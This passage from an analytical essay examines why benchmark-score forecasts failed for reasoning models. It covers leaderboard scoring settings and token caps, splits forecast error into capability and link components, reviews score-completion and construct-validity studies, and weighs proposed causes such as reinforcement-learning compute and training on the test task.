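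Users can refit these limits as new models arrive. To reduce the testing this requires, the researchers choose a small set of models that covers the whole range of compute. They recover nearly the same limits with about 20% of the usual testing budget. In the reanalysis, this shortcut had an average error of 2.2 points with 20% of the budget and 4.5 points with 5%.

### Little room to reason

The leaderboard's settings make its results hard to apply to reasoning models. EleutherAI's *Leaderboard evaluations*, the guide to the testing software, lists BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR as multiple-choice tests. For these tests, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its choice. The model doesn't write an answer, so a reasoning model cannot produce the long chain of reasoning it was trained to write.

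The limits held on the four multiple-choice benchmarks but not on IFEval and MATH, where the model writes its answer. Post-training also raised scores much more on those two than on the other four. Multiple-choice scoring may miss much of what post-training adds, in which case the four limits were stable partly because of how the leaderboard measured the models.

Written reasoning improves scores on these benchmarks. The BBH paper, whose summary EleutherAI reproduces, found that testing without it "substantially underestimates the best performance". With it, Google's PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks. The MMLU-Pro paper also found that models did better when they reasoned before answering. MuSR's limit was easy to stay within for another reason: few models beat random guessing on it, according to Hugging Face.

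GPQA scores show how much the settings could matter. The highest score in a user's copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face is 47%, while o1-preview scored 73% on the Diamond set in September 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable because the leaderboard combines several sets of GPQA questions and covers only open models. But the gap is large, and the GPQA limit fitted to leaderboard scores hardly needed to change for newer models.

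Even the written tests allowed only short answers. The maximum was 1,024 tokens per answer on MATH and 1,280 on IFEval in a log of one user's run of the leaderboard tasks, posted on Hugging Face. DeepSeek allowed its R1 models 32,768 tokens in its own tests, 32 times that MATH limit, according to AISBench's guide to reproducing published scores, *replicate llm datasets accuracy*. A reasoning model could easily reach the shorter limit before answering, and the software would then mark the problem wrong.

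Test settings may have affected the result of a small comparison from January 2025. DeepSeek had trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning produced by R1. The Hugging Face user csabakecskemeti ran the leaderboard's tests, plus HellaSwag, on this model and on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that the reasoning version was not better overall. Another user pointed out that the run had used a temperature of 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable next token, while DeepSeek recommends about 0.6. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that scores for models in this DeepSeek series vary substantially with small differences in test conditions.

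The newly evaluated models may have been allowed more tokens per answer on MATH. The highest MATH Level 5 score in the copied leaderboard is 71%, well below the late limit of 94% for models with 13 billion parameters. Either some newer models solved many more problems within about 1,000 tokens, or they were allowed more tokens, or the fitted curve rises above the actual scores. If they were allowed more tokens, part of the increase came from a change in testing. If they were not, the limit rose even though the token cap lowered reasoning models' scores, and those models would have exceeded the old limit by more with a higher cap.

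## Did the capability trend fail, or the link from capability to scores?

Newer open models exceeded the old limit on MATH Level 5 but stayed within the old limits on four multiple-choice benchmarks. These uneven results don't show which part of a forecast failed. The new models may have been more capable than forecasters expected, or the same capability may now produce a different score on some tests. In the year after o1-preview, underestimating capability probably caused the larger errors. The link between capability and scores also weakened for a time, most clearly in mathematics.

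### Splitting an error in two

Suppose a forecaster predicts a model's capability, then converts it into a score with a curve fitted to older models. Once other benchmarks have shown the model's real capability, the signed error splits into two parts:

- capability error = the old curve's score for the real capability − the forecast;
- link error = the actual score − the old curve's score for the real capability.

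Suppose again that the forecast is 50%, and that the old curve gives 73% for the model's real capability.

| Actual score | Capability error | Link error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | +23 | +12 | +35 |
| 73 | +23 | 0 | +23 |
| 50 | +23 | −23 | 0 |

The forecast in the last row is exactly right because the errors in its two steps cancel out. They might not cancel on another benchmark, where the same forecaster could miss badly.

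The agent forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025 are a real case. With strong elicitation, their forecast for January 2026 was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Both started from the same forecast of Chatbot Arena ratings, and both curves rise with the rating, so a misjudged rating would have pushed the two errors in the same direction. At least one link must therefore have been wrong too. (On SWE-bench Verified, the faulty tests may be the reason.)

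The split between trend error and link error also depends on how one measures capability. A capability score reflects what the benchmarks have in common, so a training method that raised every score in the usual proportions would count entirely as added capability. Only gains that depart from those proportions show up as link errors. The capability score must be calculated without the target benchmark. Ho and colleagues fit all their benchmarks together, so a surprisingly high score on one benchmark raises the model's estimated capability and hides part of the link error.

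A single benchmark usually predicts less well than a combined score. When Ho and colleagues predicted METR's time horizons from each of the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for their combined score. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench were worse than guessing the average time horizon.

Their logistic curves reproduce scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The data used to fit the curves include o1, o3 and GPT-5, so one curve per benchmark can evidently describe both kinds of model. But a curve fitted in August 2024 might still have mispredicted the new models' scores.

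### Do a model's scores still predict one another?

If the links between benchmarks are stable, some of a model's scores should predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this with 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23% of the possible combinations. At least 51 of the models are reasoning models. Their method converts percentages to the logit scale, standardises each benchmark, and estimates every missing score as

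overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction

The offsets measure how far the model's average and the benchmark's average are from the overall average. The correction uses two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. It multiplies each of the model's numbers by the matching benchmark number and adds the two products. This allows a model to be better at some kinds of task than its average suggests.

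Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared this method with the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, which need a block of benchmarks with scores for nearly every model. They tried two ways of supplying that block:

| Method | Median error, points | Median error, % of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score completion | 4.63 | 7.77 |
| Observational scaling law, eight best-covered benchmarks | 5.94 | 9.85 |
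| Observational scaling law, all gaps filled in first | 12.17 | 21.87 |

For comparison, predicting each benchmark's average gives a median error of about 10 points. The scaling laws were at a disadvantage because Ruan and colleagues designed them for data with under 5% of scores missing, but 77% were missing here. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider the scaling laws better suited to predicting a much stronger model from weaker ones.

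These figures come from a random holdout, which is weaker evidence than a test on later releases. The researchers hid half of each model's known scores and kept the other half, along with the scores of every other model. An estimate for o1 could therefore use scores from GPT-5, a later model. The result shows that the benchmarks were closely related in data up to May 2026, but not that the relations from early 2024 still held after reasoning models arrived.

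Their date-ordered test on 27 later models is stricter, and its results differ by type of model and by date. These are the median errors, in points, for three groups:

| Models | Number | One known score | Five known scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, February to April 2025 | 5 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Reasoning, January to April 2025 | 6 | 10.3 | 6.0 |
| Reasoning, May to November 2025 | 13 | 9.1 | 4.7 |

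(The groups leave out Kimi K2, the only clear non-reasoning model after April, as well as Grok 3 Beta and Claude Sonnet 4, which had optional reasoning modes but which the data list as non-reasoning.)

A shortage of older models cannot fully explain why the early reasoning models were harder to predict. The fit for o3 and o4-mini could use 37 older models, more than for any of the five conventional models, yet the predictions were off by 5.9 and 6.1 points when five of each model's scores were known. By the second half of 2025, when the fit included more reasoning models, the gap in error between reasoning and conventional models had nearly closed. But the groups are small, and three of the five conventional models are versions of GPT-4.1.

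Another experiment by Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggests the same thing. They sorted the 84 models by release date and predicted the scores of the newest third, using three of each new model's own scores and the scores of either the oldest or the middle third. By the dates in their list, the oldest third ends in February 2025 and consists mostly of conventional models, while every model in the newest third is a reasoning model. Predictions from the oldest third were significantly worse than those from the middle third (p = 0.002). The middle third was also closer to the newest in time and capability, so the change in training method may not be the only reason.

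The two-factor structure of the scores seems to have held for newer models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the newest 17 models from the fit, then used older models and two-thirds of each new model's scores to predict the rest. Two factors still predicted best on the logit scale, so the new models did not require a third. A forecaster could still misjudge where the new models would fall on those two factors.

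None of these errors is reported as too high or too low. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, by contrast, the language-model judge is known to have underestimated the early reasoning models in mathematics. In the study's main tests on later models, the judge's errors did not grow noticeably as a new model's lead over the strongest older model increased, so a new model's strength alone did not seem to cause the underestimation. A better explanation is that the first reasoning models reached their answers in an unfamiliar way. The judge estimates capability from written answers rather than predicting one score from another, so its errors are only indirect evidence about benchmark formulas.

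A rough comparison suggests that the error in the capability trend mattered more than the error in the link from capability to scores. GPT-5 was about 0.44 capability units above the old trend after a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model that far above the trend would score 71% when the forecast was 50%, an error of 21 points. By contrast, the early reasoning models were only about 1.6 points harder to predict than conventional ones once five scores were known. That figure understates the link error of a fixed curve, because score completion uses each model's known scores to estimate its strengths. It is also based on medians, which don't show how large the biggest misses were. The 90% intervals that Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculate are about 27 points wide.

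### How uneven the links were already

Capability has always predicted scores on some tasks poorly, so a large link error on one task does not prove that reasoning models changed anything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured link errors on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, using 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each task, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18 tasks, related them to the lowest 80% of scores on that task, and predicted the top 20%.

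Kearns's "structured" model lets an AI model's size influence its capabilities and includes task-specific noise, whereas observational scaling laws use principal components, which treat all the variation in scores as capability. The table gives mean squared errors on a transformed scale similar to the logit, not in percentage points. The last column leaves out the temporal sequences task, in which the AI model works out when a person was free during a day.

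| Method | All 19 tasks | Without temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured model | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

Model size alone was clearly the worst predictor. The difference between the other two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that difference came from the temporal sequences task. The structured model's squared error ranged from 0.08, on questions about a table of penguins, to 5.88, on temporal sequences. A forecaster who tested the model only on the penguin questions would have trusted it far too much.

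Kearns held out high scores regardless of when the models were released, so this is not a test on later releases either. The leaderboard's multiple-choice format also did not let models write out their reasoning. The unevenness must therefore have other sources.

### What each proposed cause predicts

Researchers have proposed several reasons why forecasts were too low for reasoning models. Each should leave a different pattern of errors:

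| Cause | Where forecasts should be too low | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and answer-time computation missing from the compute figure | Forecasts from pretraining compute, wherever the model can write out its reasoning | Give the same model different amounts of computation |
| Gains concentrated where a computer can check the answers | Mathematics and coding, even with capability known | Compare tasks with and without checkable answers |
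| Training aimed at the tested tasks | Popular benchmarks, but not unfamiliar tests of the same skill | Give every model the same practice before testing |

There is strong evidence that the missing computation is a cause of capability error. As Lorica noted, GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores. Computation at answer time contributes too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of s1, a model that does substantially better on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond when it can compute for longer on each answer.

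This cause doesn't necessarily change the links between scores. If a model gets the same generous budget on every benchmark, its scores can rise together. But if a developer reports mathematics scores at a high setting and coding scores at a low one, the mismatch looks like a change in the link. The public scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected may mix settings this way, which could explain some of their errors.

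Adding reinforcement learning to the compute figure would not be enough to make forecasts reliable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) relates benchmark scores to compute with two curves. One is a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The other is an S-curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is compute, R₀ the starting level, A the level at which the curve flattens, M the compute at the halfway point, and B a measure of steepness. The two curves can look alike over the range of the data and then separate. Take an S-curve that runs from 30% to 70% with B equal to 1, and a straight line that touches it at the midpoint of 50%. After a tenfold increase in compute from there, the line predicts 73% and the S-curve 66%. After a hundredfold increase, they predict 96% and just under 70%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that the better curve for extrapolation varies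 between training runs and between benchmarks. It also warns that the fitted A is not a reliable estimate of a long-run ceiling.

Gains concentrated in mathematics, where computers can check the answers, best explain the link errors there. A forecaster who estimates capability from a broad mix of benchmarks would then predict mathematics scores that are too low and knowledge scores that are too high. The uneven gains of o1-preview and the broken limits on MATH Level 5 both fit this pattern. But those limits had begun to fail in the summer of 2024, before o1-preview was released, so reasoning models can't have caused all of the failures.

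A result from Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggests that such a gap can become predictable. When they removed all other benchmarks in the target's category, such as the other mathematics tests for a mathematics target, prediction error did not change significantly (p = 0.73). By then, most of the models in the data were reasoning models. If strong mathematics scores had become normal for capable models, scores in other subjects would be enough to predict them. The result is therefore weak evidence about the first reasoning models, whose pattern of scores was still new.

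Training aimed at the tested tasks is harder to isolate. Practice on similar problems can raise a score even if the developer never uses the actual test questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, 2025) describes how a newer model may score higher because its developer prepared it better for that kind of test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point to later work linking such preparation to the second factor in their data, which contrasts coding and long documents with competition mathematics and web search.

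One remedy is to give every model the same preparation before scoring it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) does this by applying reinforcement learning to each model on the test's own questions, without the answers. The researchers also trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half, and the result eased the concern that models were simply adapting to particular questions. They cite an earlier finding that this kind of training helps base models a great deal in mathematics but adds little for models that developers have already tuned for it, such as the smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Part of a reasoning model's lead may therefore come from practice that other models could quickly get. But the tuned models may also have less left to learn because they have gained real skill, so the finding does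 not show how much of the lead comes from familiarity.

Popular benchmarks in mathematics and coding also have checkable answers, so the last two causes would often produce the same errors. Less familiar tests can help separate them. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) gave 201 Japanese riddles to 19 reasoning models and 16 others. The reasoning models solved 19.25% and the others 9.42%, a difference of 0.83 on the logit scale. Developers are unlikely to have trained specifically for these riddles, so the lead probably reflects some broader ability. However, newer models also did better, so the reasoning models may have led because they were newer on average.

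### Was progress already accelerating?

Reasoning models may also have continued an acceleration that began before them. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues this from the April 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which came before o1-preview. The paper attributes the faster pace to a broader shift, including more investment in reinforcement learning and better post-training, and treats reasoning models as only the most visible result.

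The April date is weak evidence because the method used to estimate it can place a sudden jump too early. The broader argument is more plausible. Reinforcement learning existed before o1, and developers could have been getting more out of it for months before the release. If so, a forecaster in mid-2024 was already using an outdated slope, and the error became obvious only when o1-preview came out.

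*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) offers almost the opposite account. It models capability as the product of base-model ability and reasoning ability, and argues that base-model ability had levelled off while reasoning sustained overall growth. It predicts that reasoning will start to level off too, perhaps soon. Forecasts that extend the recent trend would then be too high. So far, the Epoch index has stayed on its trend.

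Conventional models released after September 2024 help to show whether progress accelerated generally or because of reasoning models. A general acceleration should have lifted conventional models above the old trend too. GPT-4.5 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to that trend, which suggests that reasoning models were the main cause. But two models are a small sample, and developers may have saved their best data and methods for reasoning models.

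Errors in the link from capability to scores also favour a real change in 2024 and 2025. If progress had merely continued to accelerate, models should have gained in the same proportions as before, only sooner, and the old links should have held. A new training method is more likely to change the mix of strengths, and the early reasoning models were harder to predict from their other scores.

Rebuilding a capability index from only the scores available on 1 September 2024 would be a more direct test. If the index's slope had already doubled, the acceleration began before reasoning models. If the index rose steadily and the first reasoning models were still well above its trend, they caused a break that forecasters could not have predicted by extrapolating from earlier scores.
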